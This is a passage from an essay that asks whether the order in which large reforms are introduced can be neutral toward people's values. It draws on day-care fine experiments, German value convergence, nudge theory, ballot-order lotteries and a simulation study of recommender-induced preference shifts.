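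The story about the court matters because resentment of judges imposing a change could also explain the state results. Guerra, in a revised undergraduate thesis on how legalising same-sex marriage affected homophobia, found that segregation of gay and straight workers rose in states where courts legalised it and fell in states where legislatures did. If the route matters this much, a planner could mistake resentment of judges for an effect of order. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of the wider literature, describes a continuing debate over whether marriage laws change attitudes or only reflect them. On balance, the research it covers links same-sex marriage to greater public support for the rights of sexual minorities.

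American states chose their own laws, so their history can't fully separate the effect of a law from the attitudes that produced it. A field experiment in Haifa avoids this problem. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres picked at random began to fine parents who arrived more than ten minutes late 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

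Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each. The average was about 16 while the fine applied and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended, though Gneezy and Rustichini do not count the second rise as statistically significant. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8. By the end, all ten centres had the same rules again, but parents at the six were late more than twice as often as parents at the other four. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment with records for each family. Lateness again rose when the fine was introduced and rose further when it ended, this time by a statistically significant amount. Families who had often been late before the fine increased their lateness most.

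So a rule can affect behaviour after it is removed, but it is less clear that the parents' values changed. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. Parents may have feared some unstated penalty for being late too often, such as losing their child's place, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. In that case, they may have cared about the teachers' time as much as ever. Or they may have seen the teachers' patience as a kindness they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Later accounts often give only the second explanation. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), for example, say that in the original study the fine crowded out parents' social motives.

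Fines don't always backfire. When a French city began to fine parents for late pick-ups, lateness fell. But the French fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, the city justified it by the burden that lateness put on staff, and persistent offenders could lose their child's place. The contrast fits both explanations, because the city made clear to parents that worse penalties existed and also reminded them why lateness was wrong.

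The day-care experiments show that parents' behaviour can depend on past rules even when the current rules are the same, but the experiments do not vary the order of two changes. A centre could appeal to parents' courtesy and then introduce a fine, or do the reverse. The Haifa results make it plausible that the appeal would work less well after the fine, though nobody tested this.

In *Economic and Political Liberalizations* (2005), Francesco Giavazzi and Guido Tabellini studied about 140 countries between 1960 and 2000, some of which opened their economies to trade before becoming democratic and some of which did the opposite. Countries that opened their economies first did much better on almost every economic measure, including growth and investment. Giavazzi and Tabellini did not measure what people valued, though citizens who had grown richer before their first free election might well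 have come to want different things from citizens who voted first.

The order was not random in these countries either. Chile's military government opened the economy in the 1970s, and an elected president took office only in 1990. A government that can reform trade and stay in power may differ in many ways from one that falls before reforming anything. If the governments that reformed trade first also had better officials or a quieter opposition, their countries might have done well in either order.

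### Whether the differences fade

Any effect of order on values may fade, as it did in the model of pulls. Many orderings would then be neutral in effect in the long run, though not for the people who live through the transition.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln made the best-known estimate of how long such differences last. Between 1997 and 2002, the gap between East and West Germans shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. At that rate, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. They attributed about two thirds of the narrowing to people changing their minds and a third to younger Germans replacing older ones.

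Part of this convergence came from West Germans, who moved significantly toward favoring a role for the state on three of the five questions over the same years. This matters for neutrality against a baseline, because two societies can converge on values that differ from those either would have reached alone.

Convergence had slowed sharply by 2017, when the survey repeated the same questions. The gap on who should provide security in illness fell from about 18 points in 1997 to 11 in 2002, but was still about 10 in 2017. If it had kept falling by 7 points every five years, it would have closed around 2010. Even if it had kept shrinking by the same proportion every five years, as the model of pulls predicts, it would have been about 3 points by 2017. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, the gap on unemployment would close around 2025, but the gap on illness would take about another century, and the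 gap on old age even longer.

People who answered in all three years showed no significant further convergence after 2002. Most of the narrowing after that came from changes in who was alive to answer. Young people whose parents had lived in the East were also more favourable to the state on some questions, although they were born after the Wall fell. This finding is tentative because the comparison included fewer than 900 people and showed clear differences on only two of the five questions. It suggests that parents can pass on values formed under institutions their children never lived under.

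These results are mixed for a planner. A difference that lasts 30 years may be temporary for a country, but someone who was 35 in 1990 was 62 by 2017 and had already made most of their large decisions. However, Germany's gap followed decades of communism, with its own schools, newspapers and police. Two orders of the same reforms would normally produce a smaller difference, and people would live under both reforms afterwards. The reaction in the 15 American states may have been much shorter. Sloat reported in *Same-Sex Marriage Legalization Actually Changed Americans' Level of Bias* that Hehman suspected it had already evened out by 2019, though he had no data to show it.

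The philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could stop differences in values from fading at all. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he opposes the view that almost nothing people do now will affect the very long run, except causing or preventing human extinction. In the past, values could change because rulers died, regimes fell and children disagreed with their parents. MacAskill thinks technology could weaken each of these causes of change, possibly within the lifetimes of people alive today.

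The easiest way to assess his argument is to ask what made German values converge. East Germany's institutions collapsed and its people joined another state. MacAskill suggests that AI systems with stable goals could interpret and enforce a constitution indefinitely, which would make such a collapse much less likely. Older Germans died and younger ones took their place, but if people or digital minds could live for thousands of years, those who formed their values first might never leave the electorate. Many East Germans also changed their minds when they lived under a new system, but people who could choose their own future desires, or design their successors, might decide to prevent such changes.

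How much the order matters permanently would depend on when a society fixed its values. In the example of the two pulls, fixing them twenty years after both changes had taken effect would leave a lasting gap of only 0.02 between the two orders. Fixing them as soon as the second change had acted would leave a gap of 0.16. If the society fixed them between the two changes, people's values would stay at 0.7 or 0.3, making an otherwise temporary gap of 0.4 permanent. An ordering that seems neutral over fifty years might therefore not be neutral if someone decides to fix the society's values in year ten.

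MacAskill's argument explains how differences could persist, but does less to show that they will. Someone would need both the power and the desire to lock in a society's values, and people who expected to learn more might prefer to leave their values open. The German estimate is also weaker evidence against him than it first appears, because it assumed that convergence would continue at a steady rate, and on most questions the rate fell even without AI's influence. The slowdown does not support permanent lock-in, however, since the gap was still smaller in 2017 than in 1997.

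### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would make the same changes in opposite orders in comparable societies and compare what people valued afterwards. For example, a government that has to introduce two programmes, A and B, in several hundred towns but can't reach them all at once could draw lots to decide which towns get A first and which get B first. Other towns could get both on the same day, which would help separate the effect of order from the effect of pace. A few towns could get only one programme, to show whether each affects values at all.

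Researchers would have to wait until both programmes had been in place for some time before comparing the towns. When the second programme starts, people in the A-first towns have lived with A for years and have barely experienced B, so a difference then would show only that A and B have different effects. Researchers would also have to return ten or twenty years later to see whether any difference had lasted. They would need to follow the same people, because the German surveys show how much of a change can come from one generation replacing another.

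The day-care experiments show why recording behaviour isn't enough. Researchers would have to ask people what they cared about and how much, and find out what they had learned about the consequences of their choices. They might compare towns that vote on each programme with towns that don't. If order mattered only where people voted, that would suggest it affected values mainly by determining which changes people accepted.

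Detecting small effects would require large studies. In the model of pulls, strong pulls left a gap of 16 points on a 100-point scale and weak ones left a gap of 1. For a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a standard calculation suggests that detecting a 16-point difference takes about 150 people in each group. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 39,000 in each group, and more if neighbours tend to think alike. (Both figures assume an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.) A small study that found no difference would therefore rule out only large effects.

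Towns are also poor stand-ins for whole societies, because people move between them, read the same news and could get companion software from anywhere. National reforms avoid some of these problems, but there are few countries to compare, and governments rarely choose the order of reforms at random.

Differences between American states could help show whether the order of reforms affects values. *Characterizing state-level structural cisheterosexism trajectories* uses sequence analysis, a method for measuring how far two histories differ, to compare how laws and policies affecting LGBTQ people changed in each state and Washington, D.C. between 1996 and 2016. It identifies 38 distinct trajectories among the 51 jurisdictions, so at least 25 of them followed a path that no other did. The outcomes are health and access to care, but the same method could work with surveys of values. To isolate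 the effect of order, researchers would have to find pairs of jurisdictions that had similar attitudes beforehand and passed the same laws in opposite orders, and there may be very few.

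## The argument from choice architecture, applied to sequences

The best-known argument against neutral arrangements comes from *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003). Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, imagine a cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the dishes influences what customers eat. She could arrange the food to make customers better off, arrange it at random, or arrange it to make them as obese as possible, but she has to arrange it somehow. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that influence on people's choices is often inevitable, so planners should ask how to influence people rather than whether to. They use "planner" broadly, for everyone from human-resource directors to kings.

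Thaler and Sunstein's main real example is the American workplace pension. An employer can enrol new staff unless they opt out, or leave them out unless they opt in. In one study they cite, automatic enrolment raised initial participation from 49 to 86 per cent. Both rules affect how much people save, and saving nothing is not the naturally correct default. The employer could instead require everyone to choose, but that also affects the outcome, because it leads to more enrolment than an opt-in rule and less than an opt-out rule. It also imposes a decision on people who would rather not make one.

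Thaler and Sunstein also explain that when a starting point seems natural, hardly anyone notices that it is shaping preferences. An ordering could easily come to seem natural too. Thirty years after a country introduced artificial companions and then a guaranteed income, few people would wonder what they would have cared about had the income come first.

### From choices to preferences

The cafeteria argument is about what people pick, whereas the order in which a planner makes changes may affect what they want. Kniess (2021) connects the two in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*. Libertarian paternalists hold that governments should help people get what they themselves want, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. This is paternalism about means, because the government accepts people's ends and corrects only how they pursue them.

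Kniess asks what would happen if a law made the salad-first layout permanent, so that some people never ate in any other kind of cafeteria. One such lunch would not change anyone's tastes, but years of them could. People often read a default as advice or as a sign of what others do. They may try the default option and like it, and repeated exposure can make people fonder of something. Kniess argues that if governments cannot avoid influencing choices, they often cannot avoid influencing preferences either. He calls this "preference architecture".

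This creates a dilemma for libertarian paternalists. If the inevitability of influence helps to justify steering people's choices for their own good, it also helps to justify steering their ends. Libertarian paternalists could accept this, but they would have to give up their respect for people's ends, and they could no longer define people's good by preferences that the government was overriding or creating. If they instead deny that inevitability helps to justify steering ends, they must also deny that it helps to justify steering choices, and they lose their most original argument.

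Sunstein concedes that a fuel-economy label, which tells buyers about one feature of a car, may lead them to care more about that feature, but he considers this influence on ends too modest to worry about. Kniess doubts that such influence is always so modest. Schools, for example, have to decide whether children take religious education unless their parents object, and few parents would call that choice trivial. Another defence of choice architecture is that deep commitments barely respond to presentation. Kniess grants that a conservative Christian probably won't change her mind about abortion because someone rewords the question. But a sequence of large reforms is much more like laws on work, marriage and schooling, which affect people for decades, than like a few seconds of rewording. Evidence that convictions survive rewording therefore gives a planner little reassurance that they would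 survive the reforms.

Ten years before the cafeteria example, Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, argued that legal rules help shape the preferences people use to judge those rules. Every legal system has to decide who starts out owning what, and people tend to value a thing more once they have it. In one experiment he describes, 56 per cent of participants who could choose between a mug and a chocolate bar took the chocolate. When other participants were given one item and allowed to swap it for the other, 89 per cent of those who started with the mug kept it, and only 10 per cent of those who started with the chocolate swapped it.

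The experiment resembles stepwise consent on a small scale. Both groups could have either object and were free to refuse the second, yet what most people ended up with depended on which one they received first. The experiment is weaker evidence about values, because the effect may not require a change in preference. Sunstein lists other explanations, such as fear of regretting a trade, though he doubts that they explain the whole effect. In some studies the effect also shrinks as people gain trading experience.

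Sunstein then considers a government that tries to stay out of things by letting a railroad pollute. He argues that this is still acting, because the state also stops the railroad's neighbours from using force against it, and so has given the railroad a right that it will enforce. He concludes that a government can't be neutral among preferences if it has to act and doesn't know what they are until it has acted. By the same reasoning, a government that leaves companions to the market has still decided that firms may sell them. His claim has limits, since he accepts that some preferences come from social norms that operate independently of law.

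### The argument restated

Applied to sequences, the argument might run as follows:

1. A planner who carries out several changes must do so in some order.
2. Different orders lead people to different values.
3. So the planner influences people's values whichever order they pick.
4. Nobody does wrong merely by exerting an influence they can't avoid.
5. So the planner does no wrong merely by steering people's values through the order.

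It is close to true by definition that the changes need some order, provided that making them all at once counts as one. Unlike a cafeteria, which has to serve lunch, a country could do without artificial companions altogether, so a planner could avoid placing that change by dropping it. But this is a poor route to neutrality, because never introducing companions would probably affect people's values more than introducing them second.

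The claim that different orders lead to different values is much less secure. Thaler and Sunstein can point to pension plans in which a new default changed enrolment by 37 percentage points, but no study has measured how reversing the order of two national reforms affects what people value. Thaler and Sunstein also accept that defaults would matter little if everyone were fully rational, since people would pick the best option anyway. The equivalent for sequences is a set of changes that have the same effects in any order. A planner who relies on the claim therefore has to show that order affects values for the changes at hand.

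The fourth step is plausible because it is narrow. A manager doesn't wrong her customers just by putting some dish first, though she may wrong them by her choice of dish. The conclusion, however, replaces "influencing" with "steering". A planner who can't predict an order's effects influences people without steering them. The argument's critics accept that such influence is inevitable but deny that its inevitability excuses deliberate steering.

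### The objection from deliberate influence

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch stated this objection in 2010. They grant that people's choices might be just as distorted if nobody tried to shape them, but argue that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another" (quoted in Schmidt 2017, *The Power to Nudge*). They also find hidden influence more insidious than open force. A driver who resents the seat-belt law at least knows that it constrains her and decides to obey, whereas someone who brushes their teeth because of a subliminal message has made no such decision.

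This worry has some force when applied to sequences. A parliament that banned artificial companions would have to defend the ban in public. A planner who expected the income to put people off companions could instead schedule the income first, wait ten years and let the public vote against companions. The result would be much the same, but opponents would have no ban to argue against.

Till Grüne-Yanoff, another philosopher, argues that merely authorising a government to nudge reduces citizens' liberty, because it gives officials arbitrary power over them. Schmidt calls this "alien control", meaning that one party can influence another's life in ways the other does not control. The idea comes from Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which a power can make people unfree even if nobody ever uses it. Interference that people control, however, does not make them unfree. For example,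 someone who wants to eat less sugar can give their partner the key to the sweet cupboard, on condition that the partner must return it at a day's notice.

Schmidt presents the objection but rejects it, because he thinks governments can avoid alien control if their nudging is transparent and democratically controlled. That may work for a pension default, but his cupboard example suggests why a sequence is harder. Suppose a year without sweets removed the person's taste for them. They could still ask for the key, but they would no longer want to, so their right to ask would be a weaker check on their partner. Voters who can halt a programme after any step are in a similar position if the earlier steps have changed what would make them halt it.

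Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, accepts that deliberate influence is avoidable. The designer of a park could buy the most beauty for the money and give no weight to whether people will exercise there. But Grill doesn't think the designer has to, because nobody objects when an official picks the warning sign most likely to keep people away from a power station, so intending to influence behaviour can't be wrong in itself. If someone can change an arrangement without giving anything up, he argues, leaving it alone needs justification just as changing it does. Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People’s Choices*, similarly argues that people who can't avoid contributing to others' choices may consider which choices they contribute to.

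Both replies depend on the planner having authority over what is being changed. Grill says that not just anyone may paint the public rubbish bins yellow, and Pedersen's argument applies within a planner's "legitimate sphere of control". A government clearly has authority over when its payments office opens. But the critics dispute, among other things, whether it has any authority over how much its citizens care about their parents, so neither reply settles the question for sequences.

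### Carolyn and Naïve Bill

In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) offer a reply that depends on what the planner knows. They borrow Carolyn, the school-meals director in Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge*, and make her the manager of one cafeteria. She can predict the effect of every possible arrangement, including leaving the food where it is. When a customer accuses her of manipulating him, she answers that she has to pick some arrangement and has a fairly good idea what each one will lead people to eat.

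After a week at Heuristics School, Naïve Bill understands the effect of one arrangement. If he tries it out on his customers, the complaint against him stands, because he could have left that knowledge unused. Carolyn doesn't have that option, because she can predict the effects of every arrangement. Both managers control the layout, but to control its effects they must also be able to predict them. Ivanković and Moles conclude that people who can reliably predict the effects of every available arrangement take control of those effects whichever one they pick, so it makes little moral difference whether they change anything.

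They continue the story to show that leaving things alone doesn't help. Customers protest, Carolyn loses her job, and a skeleton staff unaware of the display's effects happens to recreate almost the same one. The next manager, James, knows as much as Carolyn did. He sees what the display will do and happily leaves it in place. The customer has the same grounds for complaint, if any, against James as he had against Carolyn.

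Ivanković and Moles also think that reliable prediction reduces the moral difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it. A manager might promote iron-fortified food because it is good for most customers, while knowing that it could seriously harm those with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the body. She would be accountable for the harm even though she didn't aim at it. They also cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which people tended to treat a foreseen harm as intended. They concede in a note that people do not usually treat foreseen benefits this way. The experiments are therefore less helpful for sequences, because citizens may disagree about whether weaker family ties are a harm. Those who think so might say the planner weakened the ties on purpose, while those who welcome the change might call it a side effect. The iron example is more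 persuasive, and it doesn't depend on how people use the word "intended".

If Ivanković and Moles are right, neutrality in aim matters much less when a planner can predict the effects of its choices well. This applies even if the planner introduces companions first only because the payments office isn't ready.

This seems a good answer to Hausman and Welch, who want Carolyn to refrain from imposing her will, because nothing she could do would count as refraining. It is a weaker answer to Grüne-Yanoff. If the wrong lies in holding unchecked power, telling customers that Carolyn can't help controlling what they eat confirms that she holds it. They may accept her picking a layout and still object to a system in which nobody can overrule her.

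### Who is in Carolyn's position?

Ivanković and Moles require Carolyn to have a good record of predicting which option an arrangement will promote most and which it will hold back most. She can make occasional mistakes, and she only has to predict what customers will do as a group. This is easier when there are fewer options. A prison warden who has only red and green paint, and knows that one colour calms inmates while the other agitates them, is in Carolyn's position without being an expert. Bridget can predict the effects of several arrangements but not of the others open to her. Ivanković and Moles treat inevitability as a threshold, and she hasn't reached it. Similarly, a planner with two changes has to know the effects of two possible orders, while a planner with five may have to know the effects of 120.

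Most present-day governments fall short because, although they have evidence that institutions shape values, they have no record of predicting how one order of national reforms would shape them differently from another. Officials who put the income first on a hunch that it will strengthen families resemble Bill, and the public can fairly reply that those officials could have decided on cost and readiness instead. Officials who decide on cost, with no idea of the effect on values, are more like the skeleton staff, because they influence people's values without controlling them. The inevitability argument therefore gives most governments today no excuse for deliberate steering. There may be exceptions where the prediction is easy, such as when polls clearly show that voters who accept one reform will refuse the next.

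A superhuman planner would resemble Carolyn if it could reliably predict the result of every order of changes, and of not intervening. Its human principals might then be in her position too. Ivanković and Moles note that a senior official needs no expertise of her own if she can draw on the knowledge of experts she employs.

A government with such a system might not ask it about values, or engineers might try to build a planner that schedules reforms by cost without modelling their effects on values. Ivanković and Moles consider a similar escape, in which cafeterias refuse to hire behavioural experts. They accept that this would work in principle, but think it would be hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and would sacrifice real benefits. A planner that ignored values would also miss harms it could have predicted. Ivanković and Moles mention artificial intelligence only in a note, as something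 that might one day eliminate the role of choice architect. For sequences, an AI system seems at least as likely to take over the role.

In an unplanned society, changes happen in some order, but nobody chooses it. Firms sell companions when the software works, and parliament passes the income when a majority supports it. Sunstein (2016) points out in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that defaults that grow out of custom still influence the people who live with them. But nobody has used those defaults to impose their will on anyone. This defense holds only while nobody can both foresee the effects of the order and change it. A government that can do both is in James's position, so letting events take their course is one of its choices.

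### How a sequence differs from a cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein's defence of nudging relies on people remaining free to choose otherwise, as a diner who walks past the salad can still take the burger. Nobody can opt out of having lived through a sequence that introduced the income before companions. People can refuse to buy a companion, but they will still work, marry and raise children among others whom the sequence has changed. The lack of an exit supports the claim that the influence is inevitable, but it also makes the influence harder to excuse.

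Rearranging a counter also leaves the menu unchanged, whereas large reforms add and remove options. Grill calls adding and removing options "jolting" and thinks it can shape preferences much as nudging does. A vending machine on a platform, for example, may give commuters a wish for sweets that they would not otherwise have formed. A planner who delays companions by ten years removes an option for that time, which is a larger intervention than making it less prominent.

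Diners can sometimes resist the influence of a cafeteria's layout by thinking about it. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell noted that asking people for their reasons can weaken the effect of how a choice is framed. Ivanković and Moles reply that people stop paying attention. In their example, a student named Jeff heeds posters about the layout for several days, but then exams and friends distract him and the layout influences him again. Citizens have years to reflect on how reforms have changed them, which should help. But a citizen who wonders what they would value if companions had come first has lived through only one order, so they can't compare the two directly, as a diner can compare two dishes.

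Many diners also arrive with tastes a manager can appeal to. Some want to eat well but give in when they see the desserts, so moving the desserts helps them do what they already wanted. Thaler and Sunstein suggest following the majority's choice where most people would choose the same thing from any starting point. But they also admit that people's "true" preferences may not formally exist if the layout has a large effect on what they pick. Hausman argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that Thaler and Sunstein judge choices against people's "purified" preferences, roughly those they would have with full information and self-control, even though behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking to purify.

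People's prior tastes in the cafeteria are therefore less settled than they first appear, and the cafeteria differs from sequences only in degree. Before either reform, people had views about family that a planner could consult, but they had no settled views about loyalty to a companion, because there were no companions. The order of the reforms will also change their views about family, so a planner who relies on the earlier views is favouring the values people began with.

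Carolyn built up her record by serving lunch every day, and if customers complain, she can move the salad tomorrow. A sequence of national reforms happens only once. A planner might have excellent models, but nobody could check them against earlier runs of the same reforms, or rerun the reforms in the other order if the result was bad. This makes it harder for any planner to be in Carolyn's position, and harder for the public to tell whether one is.

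The stakes also differ. Sunstein discusses a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans by Hagman and colleagues, in which roughly three quarters of the Americans accepted a company cafeteria that put healthy food at eye level, but fewer than half accepted automatic enrolment as an organ donor. Sunstein suspects that people object when a default could commit them, through inattention, to something they find burdensome or morally troubling. If so, their tolerance of the cafeteria is weak evidence that they would accept a planner's influence on how much they care about their families.

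In some of these respects, a sequence is closer to Sunstein's earlier example of legal rights than to the cafeteria. Nobody can opt out of a legal system's first allocation of rights, which comes before the bargaining it influences. But unlike an owner who can later sell a right, people can't trade away having lived through one reform before another.

### Neutrality in degrees

Sunstein insists that choice architecture is inevitable, but says its designers can still aim for neutrality among religions, between men and women, and across political views. So even for defaults, he doesn't treat neutrality as all or nothing. The inevitability argument can make it seem that way for sequences, as if no order could be better than another because none is perfectly neutral.

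The model of pulls shows how orderings could differ in degree. With only the income and companions, both orders end 0.08 away from the starting weight of 0.5. Now add Change C, perhaps a school reform that acquaints children with both ways of life, which pulls the weight 40 per cent of the way to 0.5. The six orders end as follows:

| Position of Change C | Income before companions | Companions before income | Distance from 0.5 |
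|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Between the others | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Last | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Placing the school reform last leaves people much closer to where they started than placing it in the middle. If neutrality is measured by closeness to people's present values, some of these orders are more neutral than others. But this measure needs a defence, and it faces Raz's problem with baselines. Someone who thinks people's present values came from poverty or bad schooling would see no merit in staying near them. The measure also doesn't settle the choice between orders that put the school reform last, because 0.45 and 0.55 are equally far from 0.5.

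The strength of a complaint about steering also depends on how much the order affects people's values. If the effect is weak, the orders barely differ, and a planner could reasonably choose on cost without worrying much about values. The complaint grows stronger as the difference grows, even if no order would eliminate the difference completely.

### Which way to steer

Suppose two planners can predict the effects of every order. One puts the income first because it wants people to care more about their families, and the other puts companions first because it wants them to care less. According to the inevitability argument, neither planner does wrong merely by steering. Ivanković and Moles accept this, since they claim only that an arrangement is no better for having been left unmodified. Citizens can still object that a planner has steered them in a bad direction, but then they have to argue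 about the worth of family life.

Thaler and Sunstein's answer was to steer people towards their own welfare. That gives a manager arranging dishes some guidance, at least when diners know roughly what they want. It gives much less to a planner whose choice of order helps determine what people will want. People may end up glad that they put family first under one order, and just as glad that they didn't under the other. Kniess would have governments start instead from goods that any reasonable person has cause to want, such as health and wealth, and let citizens debate the trade-offs between them.

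## Six orderings proposed as neutral, and how each fares

A planner who doesn't want to steer people's values could look for an ordering that seems to favor no direction. Six such orderings are worth testing. Most of them adapt an idea that people already use to claim neutrality elsewhere, such as on ballot papers, in constitutional law or in the design of recommender systems. If the order of the changes affects where values end up, none of the six can be neutral in effect, but they might still be neutral in aim, in treatment or against a baseline.

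### The course events would have taken

Suppose that, without a planner, firms would have started selling companions in five years and parliament would have passed the income in fifteen. A planner who keeps to that timetable can say that people will end up with the values they would have had anyway. The ordering is then neutral by definition, relative to that baseline. But the planner still has to work out what the baseline is and justify following it.

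Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure a baseline of this kind for the software that picks which posts or videos people see. They argue that anyone who chooses a recommender also implicitly chooses how it will affect users' preferences. They train a model on records of past use, predict how preferences would change under a new recommender, and compare that with how preferences would have changed "naturally". Ideally, "naturally" would mean how preferences develop in someone who can see and take in all the available content. Nobody has data on such people, so they substitute a recommender that shows items at random.

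They tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check its answer against a real user's true preferences. The table gives the total value of the items users chose under each of three recommenders, judged by three sets of preferences.

| What the recommender does | By users' preferences at the time | By their starting preferences | By the preferences they would have had with random items |
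|---|---|---|---|
| Serves current wants | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the second recommender were the most satisfied when judged by the preferences they had acquired, but their choices had negative value by their initial preferences. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat and kept users much closer to both comparison points.

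So "what would have happened anyway" can be definite enough to measure against, at least in a simulation. But setting that baseline involves many decisions. Random items still come from a catalogue that somebody compiled, and if it held ten cookery videos for every political one, users would presumably become keener on cooking. In the simulation, the two unpenalised recommenders pushed preferences towards one end of the scale, while natural preferences drifted towards the other. Carroll and colleagues call this natural drift "safe" without claiming that it is good. They mean that designers who can't say which shifts are good should stay near it, and they accept that the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless shifts.

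A recommender's designers could show random items to a few thousand new users and observe them. A planner has a harder job, because no government can withdraw from a country for twenty years to see what people come to value.

Even a planner who knew the baseline would have to defend it, and a US constitutional case illustrates the risk of taking one for granted. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Critics usually accuse the justices of overreaching. Sunstein argued instead, in his 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy" as summarised by Bernstein (2003) in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, that they treated the market as part of nature, although judge-made rules of property and contract had shaped it. On his account, they measured legislation against that market, so a law on hours looked like interference, while the rules that had set the bakers'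 bargaining position didn't look like policy at all.

Bernstein disputes this as history. In *Reply Lochnering* (2003), Sunstein answers that he never meant his article as legal history, but he still sees a close connection between the Court's narrow view of what government may do and its use of common-law baselines. Even if Bernstein is right about the justices, the point matters for orderings because people can create an arrangement without anyone remembering that they chose it.

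Even without a planner, many people would have influenced the order in which companions and the income arrived. Investors paid for the software, existing law let firms sell it, and perhaps an earlier government shelved the payments office. A planner who copies this order adopts their decisions. One could reply that nobody is in control when decisions are spread over thousands of people, which is a real advantage over a single planner. But suppose the largest companion firm had lobbied to delay the income because people with long evenings at home buy fewer companions. A planner who copied the resulting order to stay neutral would then be carrying out the firm's plan.

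### A random order

If there is no good reason to prefer any one order, the planner could draw lots. Election officials have done this for decades to order candidates on the ballot, because candidates can gain votes just by being listed first.

Until 1975, California law put incumbents first on the ballot in most statewide elections. The state's supreme court struck that rule down, and officials now draw the letters of the alphabet at random. The resulting alphabet sets the order of names in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each district after that, the top name moves to the bottom and the others move up one. This rotation puts every candidate first in about the same number of districts.

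Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used the lottery to study 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, being listed first made no detectable difference to Democrats or Republicans. In primaries, where the party label doesn't help voters tell the candidates apart, it gave candidates of either party about 2 percentage points. Candidates for the one non-partisan office gained about 2 points in general elections and 3.4 in primaries. In 7 of the 59 primaries, the effect on the runner-up may have been larger than the winner's margin. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied more than 29,000 local elections in California and also report that candidates listed first receive more votes, even when officials assign the order at random.

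Drawing lots therefore doesn't remove the effect of order. California removes most of it by rotating the names across its 80 districts, so that the candidates' advantages roughly cancel out when the votes are added up. New Hampshire also rotated names until shortly before its 2008 primaries. The state then held a fair draw, which produced the letter Z, but every precinct listed the candidates from Z onwards, so names from the start of the alphabet had the advantage of being near the top everywhere. Hillary Clinton won the Democratic primary after polls had shown her as much as 13 points behind. Miller (2010), in *Election by Lottery*, names ballot order as a possible cause that most commentators ignored.

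A society that draws lots for the order of its reforms is in New Hampshire's position, because it goes through them only once. Suppose the income moves the weight people give to family 40 per cent of the way to 1, and companions move it 20 per cent of the way to 0. From a start of 0.5, people end at 0.56 if the income comes first and at 0.64 if companions do. Tossing a fair coin to choose the order gives an average of 0.60, but any one society ends at either 0.56 or 0.64.

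The average isn't neutral between the two values either. Both outcomes lie above 0.5, so even a loaded coin could not bring the average back to where people started. The coin gives each order an equal chance, but the list of changes favours family because the income is the stronger influence. Whoever compiled the list had more effect on values than the coin will. If a programme has five equally strong changes and three of them loosen family ties, a random draw puts one of those three last 60 per cent of the time. The last change has the most effect on the final value.

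Ivanković and Moles raise a different objection to random layouts, which is that it is sometimes hard to say what randomising would involve. A landscape architect can't easily randomise a park, nor can a doctor easily randomise the way she explains a diagnosis. This is less of a problem for reforms, because a planner can randomise their order by shuffling slips of paper.

Their other objection is stronger here. Someone who leaves the choice entirely to chance gives up the power to veto a harmful result. A random draw might put companions on sale to children ten years before any law governs what the software may say to them. The planner could remove the harmful orders beforehand and draw from the rest, but Ivanković and Moles think this concedes the main point. They ask why planners who may remove arrangements that do harm shouldn't also remove the ones that do no good.

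The planner could respond by excluding only the orders that nearly everyone would reject. Citizens who disagree about the worth of family life may still agree that children shouldn't have untested software. But the planner would have to defend each exclusion, and a long list of them could leave only one order to draw.

Drawing lots is neutral in aim, because the planner doesn't choose the order for its effect on values or for any other reason. It also doesn't put anyone under the planner's control in the way that critics of nudging fear. It treats family-minded and independent-minded people equally before the draw, when both have the same chance, but afterwards one group goes first and the other waits.

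### The order people ask for

A planner could ask the public which change they want next, carry it out, wait until people have got used to it and ask again. This goes further than stepwise consent because the planner no longer chooses what to offer first. In the earlier voting example, that choice was enough to settle the result.

It also makes the outcome depend heavily on opinion at the start. Suppose 51 people in a town of 100 vote for the income first and 49 vote for companions. If three of the 51 had been too ill to vote, companions would have won by 49 to 48. The first result changes people's values before the next vote, so the town can't correct for such absences by voting again.

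The winners may not get more of what they care about. In the earlier example of two equal pulls, a family-minded majority that asks for the income first ends at 0.42, but it would have ended at 0.58 if it had lost the vote. This can happen without anyone cheating them, because the order that gives them what they want soonest may not be the one that best preserves their reasons for wanting it.

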